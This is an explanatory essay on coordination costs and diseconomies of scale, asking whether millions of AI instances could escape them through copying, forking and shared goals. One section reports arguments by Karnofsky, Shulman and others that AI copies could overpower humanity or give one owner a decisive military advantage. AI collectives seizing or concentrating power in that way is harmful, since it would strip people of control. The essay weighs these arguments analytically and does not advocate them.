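# Diseconomies of scale and coordination costs in very large collectives of AI instances

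## Why do organizations become harder to run as they grow?

A diseconomy of scale is a rise in the cost of each unit of output as an organization grows. An economy of scale is a fall in that cost, and in most organizations growth pushes the cost in both directions at once. A manufacturer that doubles its output does not need a second research laboratory, so it can spread the cost of the first over more units. But it also has more people to recruit, inform and direct, and past some size this work can grow faster than output. Economists, engineers and military theorists have studied this problem for about a century, nearly always in human organizations.

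AI developers can run many separate copies of one trained model, called instances, as a collective that works towards a single goal. Whether a collective of millions of instances would become as unwieldy as a human organization of that size depends on what causes the human difficulties. Some come from human limitations, such as slow speech and the years it takes to become an expert. Others come from the work itself and would affect any group of workers who had to do it together.

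### Where a firm stops growing

Economics textbooks draw average cost as a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as output grows. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) describes a curve with a long, flat bottom as closer to what economists observe, with costs rising only at very high output, if at all. That would explain why large and small firms survive side by side in the same industry, but not why costs would ever start to rise.

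The usual explanation goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists at the time held that prices coordinate production by drawing labour and materials to wherever they are worth most. Inside a firm, however, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate so well, and answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and in a long contract they cannot foresee exactly what they will want. An employment contract avoids much of this expense because the worker agrees once to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later.

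Coase then asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. He suggested that as a firm grows, each additional transaction may cost more to organize, and the person in charge may make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. The firm may also have to pay more for what it uses, for instance because able people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organizing it in another firm.

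The limit on a firm's size depends on how the cost of organizing work internally compares with the cost of using markets, so cheaper communication does not always favour large organizations. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms by making distant operations cheaper to direct, but he added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it cut the cost of using markets by more. A firm can leave much of its work to others. According to Canbäck and colleagues, Toyota employed 215,000 people directly in 2000, but its sphere of influence, including suppliers and distributors, probably took in more than a million. Coase also thought that organizing costs would rise with the distance between operations, their dissimilarity and the likelihood of price changes. He therefore expected growth to raise these costs, since it tends to bring in operations that are farther away or of a different kind.

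### Spans, layers and channels

Coase did not describe what the person in charge runs out of, but simple arithmetic gives a first idea. A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates they direct, and a layer is one level of managers. If every manager has a span of *s*, one layer can direct *s* workers, two can direct *s*², and *L* can direct *s*ᴸ. An organization of *N* workers therefore needs log *N* / log *s* layers, rounded up. For a million workers, the numbers of layers are as follows.

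| Span of control | Layers | Managers | Managers per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 111,111 | 111 |
| 100 | 3 | 10,101 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 1 |

If each manager supervises 10 people, growing from one million workers to ten million adds only one layer of management, and the organization still needs about one manager for every nine workers. The payroll for managers therefore grows in proportion to the workforce and is not a diseconomy of scale. Large organizations are harder to run because reports and orders must pass through every layer, six in the case of one million workers, and each manager summarizes, delays or misunderstands some of them. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this loss of control in 1967.

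Workers also have to deal with one another, not just with managers. Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's Operating System/360 project, described this problem for software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His best-known sentence, now called Brooks's law, is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, but he gave a more careful argument for it. People and months are interchangeable, he reasoned, only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as when they reap wheat. When a task requires communication, each person added to the team brings two extra burdens.

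Organizations become harder to run as they grow partly because every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work. Nobody can divide up that learning, so the total training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. In an example from Brooks, three programmers have four months for a job of 12 man-months, and they reach the first monthly milestone a month late. Suppose the manager underestimated only that first stage. Nine man-months of work remain, with two months to do it in, so the manager adds two people. One of the three veterans spends a month training them, which uses three unplanned man-months, one for the trainer and two for the newcomers. The team also loses some finished work when it redivides the job from three parts into five. After the third month, well over seven man-months of work remain, but five people can do only five in the month left,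 so the product is as late as it would have been if nobody had joined.

The other burden is communication between workers. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, *n* workers have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels between them. Three workers have three channels, ten have 45, and a million have about 500 billion. If each of a million workers spent one second a year on each colleague, each would spend about 278 hours a year on communication, or about seven working weeks. Training grows in proportion to the workforce, but the number of channels grows roughly with its square, so in a large enough group the time spent on communication would cancel out everything the extra workers produced.

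No real organization uses all of these channels. In his chapter on the tower of Babel, Brooks argues that the purpose of organization is to avoid them. With division of labour and specialization, most pairs of workers have nothing to discuss. Authority can then follow a tree, in which each person answers to one superior. Communication doesn't fit that tree well, because people in distant branches sometimes need to work together, so firms add committees, task forces and staff groups.

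Replacing the channels with a record that everyone reads still leaves a quadratic burden: if each of *n* workers writes a fixed amount and all of them read everything, total reading grows with the square of *n*. Brooks's project gave every programmer a workbook containing all the project's documents, and within six months it was about five feet thick. Changes arrived at some 150 pages a day, and filing them took up a significant part of the working day until the team moved to microfiche, which did not reduce the reading. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed the opposite policy, under which programmers see only the precisely defined interfaces of their colleagues' work and never its interior. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster in 1975, but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) he wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." Hiding information can still cause problems,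 since a badly defined interface will produce errors that neither side can see.

### Five kinds of cost

The costs in these accounts fall into five categories: acquiring workers, spreading expertise, processing information, dividing work, and conflicting interests. They overlap in practice but have different causes, and changing the nature of the workers would not affect them all in the same way.

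Acquiring workers means finding, hiring and training them, and replacing those who leave. According to the *Notes and References* to Brooks's book, V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought that a large project could sustain staff growth of 30 per cent a year, and that faster growth would strain the informal contacts it depends on. The notes also report that F. J. Corbató of MIT advised long projects to expect 20 per cent of their people to leave each year. These are rules of thumb from one industry, but at 30 per cent a year a staff of 100 would take about 35 years to reach a million.

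Expertise is hard to spread because few people have it, while the problems that need it turn up throughout the organization. A company with one good tax lawyer for every thousand employees can send hard tax questions to that lawyer, which takes time and creates a queue, or teach tax law to people who will rarely use it.

One manager cannot understand every aspect of a complex organization, so growth adds layers of management, which slow the flow of information. Canbäck and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that large organizations cut down on messages by coding them into rules and standard categories, which loses some of the content and makes the organization rigid. Some facts may never reach the centre in a usable form, as Friedrich Hayek argued about central planning.

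How hard it is to divide work depends more on the task than on the workers. According to Brooks, the number of months a project needs depends on the steps that must be done in sequence, and the largest useful number of workers depends on the number of independent subtasks, because any extra workers would have nothing separate to do.

Much of the economic literature on large firms is about conflicting interests. Employees shirk when nobody is watching, and watching them costs money. Managers enlarge their departments because power and pay come with size. In Robert Axtell's computer simulations, which Canbäck and colleagues describe, successful firms grow until free riders overrun them. A collective whose members all shared one goal would not have these costs. Real AI systems might not share one goal, but assuming that they do isolates the other four kinds of cost, which remain even when nobody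 shirks or lies.

### What researchers have measured in human firms

Williamson predicted four problems in large firms: employees feel alienated, leaders lose touch with staff and shareholders, pay follows tenure and rank instead of merit, and messages get distorted between layers. Canbäck and colleagues tested these predictions on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 data. Company accounts don't directly measure any of the four, so they used substitutes: labour cost per unit for alienation, the age of the company and the tenure of its officers for insularity, research spending as a share of sales for weak incentives, and the number of hierarchical levels for distortion.

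All four rose with the number of employees, but their effects on performance differed considerably. In the final statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in insularity was associated with growth about half a standard deviation lower, and weak incentives lowered profitability by about 0.4 standard deviations. The number of levels had no effect distinguishable from chance. Economies of scale raised profitability by nearly 0.5 standard deviations. Together with good governance and a narrow focus, they roughly offset the losses, so size alone was a poor guide to performance.

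The clearest damage came from insulated leaders and weak incentives. Both largely involve conflicting interests, so a collective with shared goals may suffer less from them. The inconclusive result on layers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a count of levels is a crude measure of distortion, and firms whose hierarchies worked badly may have reorganized or shrunk before 1998. The study also covers only one year and one sector, and it cannot show what would happen to a given firm as it grew.

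Software projects offer evidence closer to Brooks's argument, since online repositories record who changed which file and when. Scholtes and colleagues (2016) examined 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew, according to a summary in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019). They traced part of the fall to coordination by measuring how often developers had to revise code that others had written. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued instead that open-source output rises faster than the number of contributors. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues revisited the disagreement using what they believed to be the largest curated collection of projects, and examined how the choice of productivity measure affects the answer. Their results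 supported Brooks, and a replication, *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), found the same negative relationship between team size and productivity with each of four software tools.

On balance, this evidence suggests that output per person falls as teams grow, but the cause is less certain. Scholtes and colleagues counted as a team member anyone who had contributed within the previous 295 days, and many people contribute to an open-source project only once. A large team by that definition would show low average output even if coordination took no effort. Very small teams may benefit from growth. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reports a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output rose faster than headcount, though this advantage began to fade above ten members.

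Some employers have grown very large despite these problems. Canbäck and colleagues opened their article by asking why the largest businesses have a few hundred thousand employees and not ten or a hundred million, but Walmart had already passed a million by then. It has employed about two million people for well over a decade, and Amazon passed one million in 2020. Human limitations evidently do not stop a firm from growing past a few hundred thousand employees. But most Walmart and Amazon employees work in stores and warehouses that closely resemble one another, and a shelf-stacker in Ohio seldom needs to consult one in Texas. Such work is much more like Brooks's wheat field than his operating system, so the size of these firms is weak evidence that a million people could design a single product together.

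## Why might AI copies escape these costs?

Copies of an AI model may not share the human limitations that hold back large firms. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a developer can load the same weights onto as many computers as it can afford. Several writers have concluded that copies could form organizations far larger and more coherent than any people have built.

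In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the fullest case that AI copies might escape these costs. He imagined a company in which AI fills every job, from engineer to chief executive, once AI can do almost anything a person can. He was only 25 per cent sure that this picture was roughly right.

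### Copy, merge, scale, evolve

Patel argued that a firm with one AI engineer as good as Google's best could run a million copies of it, with no hiring and no new training. It could also copy a small team whose members work well together and put the duplicates on a thousand projects. He expected copying to change management even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, so the company has about 30,000 middle managers. In the imagined firm, copies of an "AI Sundar" would replace them all. The copies would apply the same judgement to every product plan and code review, and none would put a career or a department ahead of the company.

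That last step assumes that all the copies pursue one goal. They may not, because copies share weights but not instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy with a different starting prompt might have very different goals. The copies' goals may also diverge as they gain experience on different tasks.

The second step is merging what the copies learn. A human chief executive knows the company through filtered reports and a few meetings. Patel's central AI would absorb the experience of every copy, through written summaries, direct changes to its weights, or the internal numerical representations that a model computes as it works. Since the copies and the central AI are the same model, they could exchange these representations without turning them into words, and Patel expected "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

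Even if copies understood each other perfectly, they would still have a great deal to read. AI models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and the context window is the amount of text an instance can take into account at once. In a 2026 forum comment, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of one million tokens. If ten instances each write 900,000 tokens of reasoning, none of them can follow the others in full, because the other nine have produced 8.1 million tokens. Communicating through internal representations might fit more information into less space. But Patel suggested in a footnote that firms may prefer to keep communication in tokens, because a narrow channel forces its users to compress information into insight.

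In the third step, scaling, the cost of filling a role falls to the cost of the compute (processing capacity) it uses. Talent is no longer scarce, so the firm has to decide where extra compute is worth most. Patel thought it was worth most at the top, and that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running its central AI, which could simulate a regulator's response to a takeover bid or compare a thousand strategies before choosing one. Cheaper, specialized copies would do the routine work. The money spent on the central AI would pay for one mind to think longer rather than for more workers, so it could be worthwhile even if large numbers of copies worked together badly.

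The last step, evolution, concerns whole firms. Patel quoted the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why no exceptional corporation had cloned itself and taken over every market. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. An AI firm could copy itself, along with its working habits, and the most successful versions would spread. Patel therefore expected firms to become much larger, but he did not predict that one would take over the whole economy, partly because a firm's internal plans still need an outside test such as profit and loss.

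If all this worked, it would solve most of the problems that make human firms unwieldy. Copying would save most of the time and money spent on acquiring workers and spreading expertise, merging would let copies process information with less effort, and a shared goal would end conflicts of interest. But the argument gives no reason to expect that tasks would become easier to divide.

### Earlier versions

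Carl Shulman made a similar argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) about emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. He predicted that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation in its most productive state, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Frequent deletion would also keep the group's values stable, because no copy would last long enough for its values to drift. In a January 2010 seminar, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

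Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller intellects, which becomes more capable as it gains members or organizes them better. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, such a system is especially good at tasks that split into parallel parts. Bostrom also expected copied digital minds to have goals that are well aligned with one another.

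In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued from numbers alone that AI copies could defeat humanity, even if none were cleverer than a skilled person. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. But he assumed that the copies would coordinate, and without that assumption the comparison with an army is much weaker.

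### A threshold for size

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) turned the idea into an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence*. They say human organizations get diminishing returns from growth because people have limited attention, much of their knowledge is hard to put into words, and each has private career concerns. They argue that copies of one model need not share these limitations, since they have the same weights, can hand over their complete working state and can pursue a common objective.

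The model separates competence, which is skill at the work itself, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In its worked example, a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and an average coordination score *c* has

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. When *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker therefore peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. When *c* is above 1, workers gain more from their colleagues' output than they lose in divided attention, so output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

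The formula gives the following results. The last two columns apply to firms that are already large, whose total output grows roughly as *m* to the power *c*.

| Coordination score | Best size | Output with 10 times the workers | Output with 100 times the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.95 | 34 | 8.9 times | 79 times |
| 0.99 | 174 | 9.8 times | 95 times |
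| 1.1 | no limit | 12.6 times | 158 times |

Competence does not appear in the formula for best firm size, so a model could surpass every human at every task and still work best in firms of about seven if it coordinated only as well as the average person. The coordination score has little effect on best size until it gets close to the threshold of 1, where the effect becomes enormous. A best size of one million requires a score within two millionths of 1. Imas and colleagues therefore expect a sudden shift to giant AI firms if coordination passes the threshold, but only in markets where buyers want almost unlimited output. They think current models are still fairly poor at coordinating, and they consider whether and when AI will pass the threshold an empirical question.

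They also admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and the sharp threshold depends on it. The formula gives a group of workers the same score at every size, but real instances that cooperate well in a group of a thousand might cooperate badly in a group of a million.

Better coordination might not produce larger firms. Patel cites Coase for the view that firms grow as their internal costs fall, but AI may also lower the cost of using markets. *The Headless Firm* (2026), whose authors sell infrastructure for AI agents, predicts a "Great Unbundling" in fields where knowledge changes quickly, with work moving from large companies to tiny specialized agents linked by shared protocols. Such an economy could coordinate as much activity as a giant firm, but control would be spread over many owners.

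### From size to strategic power

It matters who controls a large collective because they might use it against rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who expect advanced AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in weapons and other technology large enough to overpower everyone else. Adding instances is one possible route to such a lead. If a collective of a million instances is as coherent as a team of ten, its owner can buy more chips, run more copies and get proportionally more weapons research or military planning, so whoever has the most compute could turn it directly into power.

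Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as its nearest rival, and each side puts all its instances on one large project. By the formula above, a coordination score of 1.1 gives the leader nearly 13 times the rival's output. A score of 0.5 gives it only about three times as much, and a rival whose instances were three times as competent would nearly match the leader's output. With scores close to zero, extra copies would add almost nothing.

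Steep losses would protect rivals only partly, because the leader could divide its copies among separate projects. In an example from Imas and colleagues, twelve programmers produce 57.2 units in one firm and 59.5 in two firms of six, so they split up. A government could likewise split a million instances into small teams and have each search different programs for security flaws. The amount of code searched would grow in proportion to compute, even if a million instances worked badly as a single team. Steep losses would therefore protect rivals more from a weapon that required one huge design project than from many small attacks.

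Shulman described how an early lead might become permanent. If emulations allowed an economy to double in size within weeks, a country that used superorganisms could soon have enough economic and military power to disarm the others. It might also accept risks that its rivals would not, because a superorganism that lost 90 per cent of its population in a war could replace the lost copies as soon as it had new hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes less violent methods, in which a country or company with a temporary lead buys up scarce minerals or shapes international rules before others see their importance.

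Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. One of his worries was that a dictator or a rogue company might control them and dominate the world. Some of that danger comes from their speed and skill, and would remain even if they cooperated no better than people do.

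### Limits that copying leaves in place

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei explained that such a population would not transform everything at once, because five factors limit what intelligence can achieve. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cell cultures take days or weeks to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where intelligence cannot replace a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow the adoption of new technology, and physical laws also set limits.

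These factors would hold back a million instances even if coordinating them took no time or effort. They would also help rivals keep up, since a leader with a hundred times the compute has to wait just as long for a cell culture to grow. Amodei still thought that many more talented researchers could speed up major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, partly because many of those discoveries do not depend on one another. He also expected that intelligence would make it possible to get around some of the limits over time. The economist Tyler Cowen, commenting on the essay at Marginal Revolution, expected slower progress because he thought human imperfections and existing institutions would be harder to get past.

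The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. In a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that a team that starts out tiny on a global scale would have to become better than everyone else combined, including other AI teams, at stealing resources or at improving itself, and do so within hours to months. Neither very capable machines nor fast worldwide growth would be enough. Most firms and nations, he observed, are already more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet law, competition and politics keep them largely under control, and small organizations survive beside large ones. But these are human organizations, and human limitations may have held back their growth. Hanson mentioned a strong economy of scale as one way a single project might pull ahead, and a coordination score above 1 would be an example.

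Hanson has also questioned how much copies would gain from shared values. Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, he wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge without losing what each has learned, and a single generalist copy may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson accepted that workers copied from the same trained mind would coordinate a bit better than strangers. He expected this to make organizations somewhat larger, but saw no reason it would lead to one that covered the world.

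A more basic reply is that much of the cost of coordination comes from the work itself. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models human managers who use AI, and assumes that the coordination cost of each working relationship falls as AI improves, but never below a floor. If each relationship initially takes a tenth of a manager's time and the floor is a hundredth, better AI can raise the number of relationships a manager can handle from 10 to nearly 100, but no higher. The floor may represent uncertainty about what to do next, or the need to hold someone accountable. Because the floor is an assumption, the model is not evidence that one exists, but if one does, easier communication alone will not remove it.

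Brooks's comparison of reaping wheat with building an operating system suggests why coordination costs might have a floor, even among copies. Imas and colleagues treat coordination as an ability that workers have, but the same people can reap a field with almost no talking and need constant meetings to write software together. Copies' ability to coordinate would presumably also vary with the kind of work. Two instances with identical weights might understand each other's half of a design perfectly, but each would still need to find out what the other had decided an hour earlier, and to redo its own half whenever that decision affected it.

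## What does copying trained workers save?

A company that hires someone pays for the search and then for months in which the newcomer produces little and takes up colleagues' time. A developer that starts another copy of a trained model skips the search and most of the teaching. But the new copy has no information about the project it is joining, so every time it starts afresh it has to learn what others on the project are doing and why.

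### The cost of a new employee

Economists usually measure hiring costs by asking employers what they spend on recruitment and how long new staff take to settle in. In *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012) used Swiss data to estimate that hiring a skilled worker costs an average of 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on firm size. Muehlemann's *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* puts the German average at a little over eight weeks' wages, or 4,700 euros.

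A later Swiss study, *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (2018), put the average hiring cost at about 16 weeks' wages. Searching for candidates accounted for only 21 per cent. Work that colleagues lost while showing the newcomer what to do made up 26 per cent, and the remaining 53 per cent, about eight and a half weeks' wages, came from formal training and the newcomer's low output at first. If that 53 per cent were all lost output, and a newcomer started at half the normal rate and improved steadily, reaching full productivity would take about 34 weeks.

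Hiring many people at once costs more per person. Muehlemann found that total hiring costs in Germany rose by 1.3 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the number of hires. If that ratio held over a large expansion, a firm hiring ten times as many people would pay about 20 times as much, or twice as much per hire.

When someone leaves, the employer pays these costs again and loses what that person knew. Equitable Growth, an American research organization that argues for stronger labour standards, estimates from 31 case studies that finding a replacement costs an average of 40 per cent of annual salary (Equitable Growth 2020; *Methodological Appendix* 2020). The output lost through turnover is harder to measure. As the economists Kuhn and Yu point out, low productivity can itself cause workers to leave, so a link between turnover and low productivity does not show that turnover reduced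 productivity.

Unexpected deaths avoid that problem because they are unrelated to how well the firm was doing. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms that had lost a worker in this way with similar firms that had not. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 per cent in the following year, and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that the firms could not easily hire a substitute and were paying to keep the staff they had. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or specialist died, workers in other occupations earned less.

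Jäger and colleagues calculated from these changes that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary, whereas survey estimates are typically about one month's pay. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on the economic model used, but the model includes costs that surveys miss, such as the raises that keep colleagues from leaving and the loss of someone who knew the firm well.

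Moon and colleagues, in *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, studied electronics plants in China that replace their workforce three times a year and still produce devices worth tens of billions of dollars. Presumably a newcomer can learn most assembly-line jobs quickly and needs to know little about what the previous worker was doing.

### Penrose's limit on growth

The economist Edith Penrose argued that the need to absorb newcomers limits how fast a firm can grow, even if it has plenty of money and customers. According to *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024), she spent the summer of 1954 at the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemicals maker, before publishing *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* in 1959.

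Tan and Mahoney (2007) set out her argument in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*. A firm's experienced managers work as a team, and they have to understand and approve its plans. An outsider cannot join that team and be useful immediately, because the way it makes decisions is too complex to write down. Newcomers learn it by working beside the existing managers, whose time is limited. A firm that expands too quickly will therefore make mistakes, and because its managers are too busy to train anyone, it will also be short of experienced people in the next period. Growth then stalls until the newcomers have learned the business and the managers have finished setting up the new operations.

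Suppose running the existing business takes a share *r* of each experienced manager's time, and training one new manager takes *h* years of an experienced manager's time. The number of experienced managers can then grow by at most (1 − *r*)/*h* a year. For example, if running the business takes 80 per cent of their time and each newcomer needs half a year of it, the limit is 40 per cent a year. This limits how fast the firm can grow but not its eventual size, which distinguishes Penrose's argument from Coase's.

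Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, found that Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996 grew more slowly after fast organic growth, which excludes staff gained by buying other companies. Acquisitions seemed to help these firms grow afterwards, perhaps because they bring in experienced managers. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the test on more than 100,000 Dutch firms and found the same slowdown after organic growth. In the Dutch data, however, acquisitions also slowed growth at first and helped only after two to four years.

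It is less clear that a shortage of managers causes the slowdown. Lockett and colleagues thought fast-growing firms might have used up their easiest opportunities, and they cite the economist Paul Geroski's doubt that the costs of adjusting to growth are very high. Tan and Mahoney offer more direct evidence. Japanese manufacturers that sent more of their own staff to a new American subsidiary were better able to keep it growing, which fits Penrose's view that people who already know the firm are the scarce resource. However, the staff they sent were no longer available to work in Japan.

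### Briefing a million copies

Economists separate general skills, which are useful in any firm, from knowledge of one firm. Copies of a model share its general skills through their weights, but the weights do not normally contain last week's design decisions or the approaches that have already failed, so each new instance has to read about these in its context window. A copy would already know most of the technology that Brooks's new programmers had to learn, but like them it would have to learn the goals and the plan of work.

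Suppose a developer starts a million instances and gives each one a brief of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words of plans, documents and code. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the briefing costs $1.60 per instance, or $1.6 million in total. Hiring a worker in Switzerland costs 16 weeks' wages on average. At that rate, hiring a million people on salaries of $50,000 would cost about $15 billion.

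Caching makes the briefing much cheaper. As a model reads a text, it calculates internal numbers for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can store these numbers and reuse them for any request that begins with exactly the same text. Fable 5.2's price for cached text is $0.20 per million tokens, which cuts the cost of the brief to four cents per instance, or $40,000 for a million. The first reading costs 25 per cent more than usual under the rules in Anthropic's *Pricing*, or $2 for this brief. Briefing *n* instances then costs $2 + $0.04(*n* − 1). The average cost falls as *n* grows, whereas German employers paid more per person when they hired more people. A million instances would probably need several data centres, and each might have to process the brief itself, but a thousand such readings would cost only $2,000.

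These figures cover reading the brief once, but a working instance has to read it many times. A model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains, so the software resends the whole context at every step. By the time an instance has edited a file, run a test and looked at the result, the software has sent the brief several times. The table shows what the brief alone would cost if each instance took 100 steps.

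| How the instances read the brief | Cost per instance | Cost for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at full price | $1.60 | $1.6 million |
| Once, from the cache | $0.04 | $40,000 |
| 100 times, at full price | $160 | $160 million |
| 100 times, from the cache | $4 | $4 million |

A developer can prepare one instance and copy it instead of writing a brief. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code, its programming tool. An ordinary helper instance starts with a fresh context and a message describing its task, but a "fork" inherits the entire conversation of the instance that started it and reuses the cached text. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes the same arrangement for models from Alibaba, a Chinese company. Forking also avoids paying for the same reasoning again. If the first instance wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning while it studied the project, that would cost $2 at Fable 5.2's output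 price of $40 per million tokens. A million instances doing the same would cost $2 million, but a million forks could read the finished reasoning from the cache for $10,000.

Forking avoids much of the problem Penrose identified with blueprints. Nobody has to decide what a newcomer needs to know, because the fork receives the full record, including failed attempts that a summary might leave out. The experienced worker also doesn't have to stop working to teach, or move to another site as the Japanese managers did. But a fork can inherit only what fits in one context window, and that information starts to go out of date as soon as other instances do more work.

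Corrections can be expensive because the cache works only for text that matches exactly from the beginning. A change near the top of the brief forces the model to reprocess everything after it, including the work each instance has done since. If a million instances have each built up 500,000 tokens of work, reprocessing it would cost $4 million at the normal input price. Adding the correction at the end is much cheaper, but the outdated statement stays in the brief, and each instance rereads it at every step.

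### Sixteen agents and 2,000 fresh starts

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini described a project that newcomers constantly joined in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. The project used two billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000.

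Whenever an agent's session ended, the software started another in a fresh container (an isolated working environment), with no memory of the last. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, so each of the 16 places got a new agent about nine times a day, whereas the Chinese factories took four months to replace their workers once. Each new agent was as skilled in general as the last, but the agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially once the project was large. Carlini told them to keep extensive guides and progress files and to update these often. An agent claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder, and an agent stuck on a bug would often leave a list of what it had tried.

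Even so, the agents often wrote code for functions that the compiler already had, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes. Agents that kept their memories might have made fewer of these mistakes, but Carlini did not test any, so it is hard to say how many mistakes came from starting fresh and how many from the model's limits.

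Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests they used to check their progress. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the new compiler's share. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files, and only with the work divided this way did the extra agents become useful.

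### Replacing the whole workforce

Human turnover is gradual, and in most firms the people who stay can teach those who arrive. A collective that runs on one model can replace every worker on the same day. That can be a great advantage, because no employer could improve the skills of a million people so much overnight. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming ability, up from its predecessor's 32.4 per cent, and it costs a fifth less per token.

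The new model can read its predecessor's notes, but it can't use the cache, because each model has its own. If a million instances each held 500,000 tokens of context, reprocessing all of it with the new model would cost $4 million. Instructions and tests fitted to the old model's habits might also need revision. Carlini's would, because he designed them around weaknesses such as Claude's inability to tell the time. And if all the instances run on the same model, they can all become unavailable at once. Anthropic's product page records a period when Fable 5 was unavailable to customers. A developer could guard against this by keeping a second model ready, but would then have to maintain instructions and tests for both.

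### Where the limit moves

In the formula for Penrose's limit on growth, *h* is the time needed to train a newcomer. Forking a trained instance reduces *h* almost to zero, so the limit practically disappears for knowledge that fits in a context window. Other limits then determine how fast the collective can expand.

The supply of compute is still a limit. Copying a worker costs almost nothing, but running the copy costs as much as running the original. Carlini's agents cost about $89 a day each, so a million of them would cost $89 million a day, or about $33 billion a year, and the $1.6 million briefing would be a minor expense. Money may not be enough to buy that capacity at short notice. Anthropic sets rate limits for its customers, and those who need more than the highest standard tier allows have to arrange it with the company. Chips and data centres take time to add, as Penrose's managers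 do, but unlike new managers they do not have to learn from those already there.

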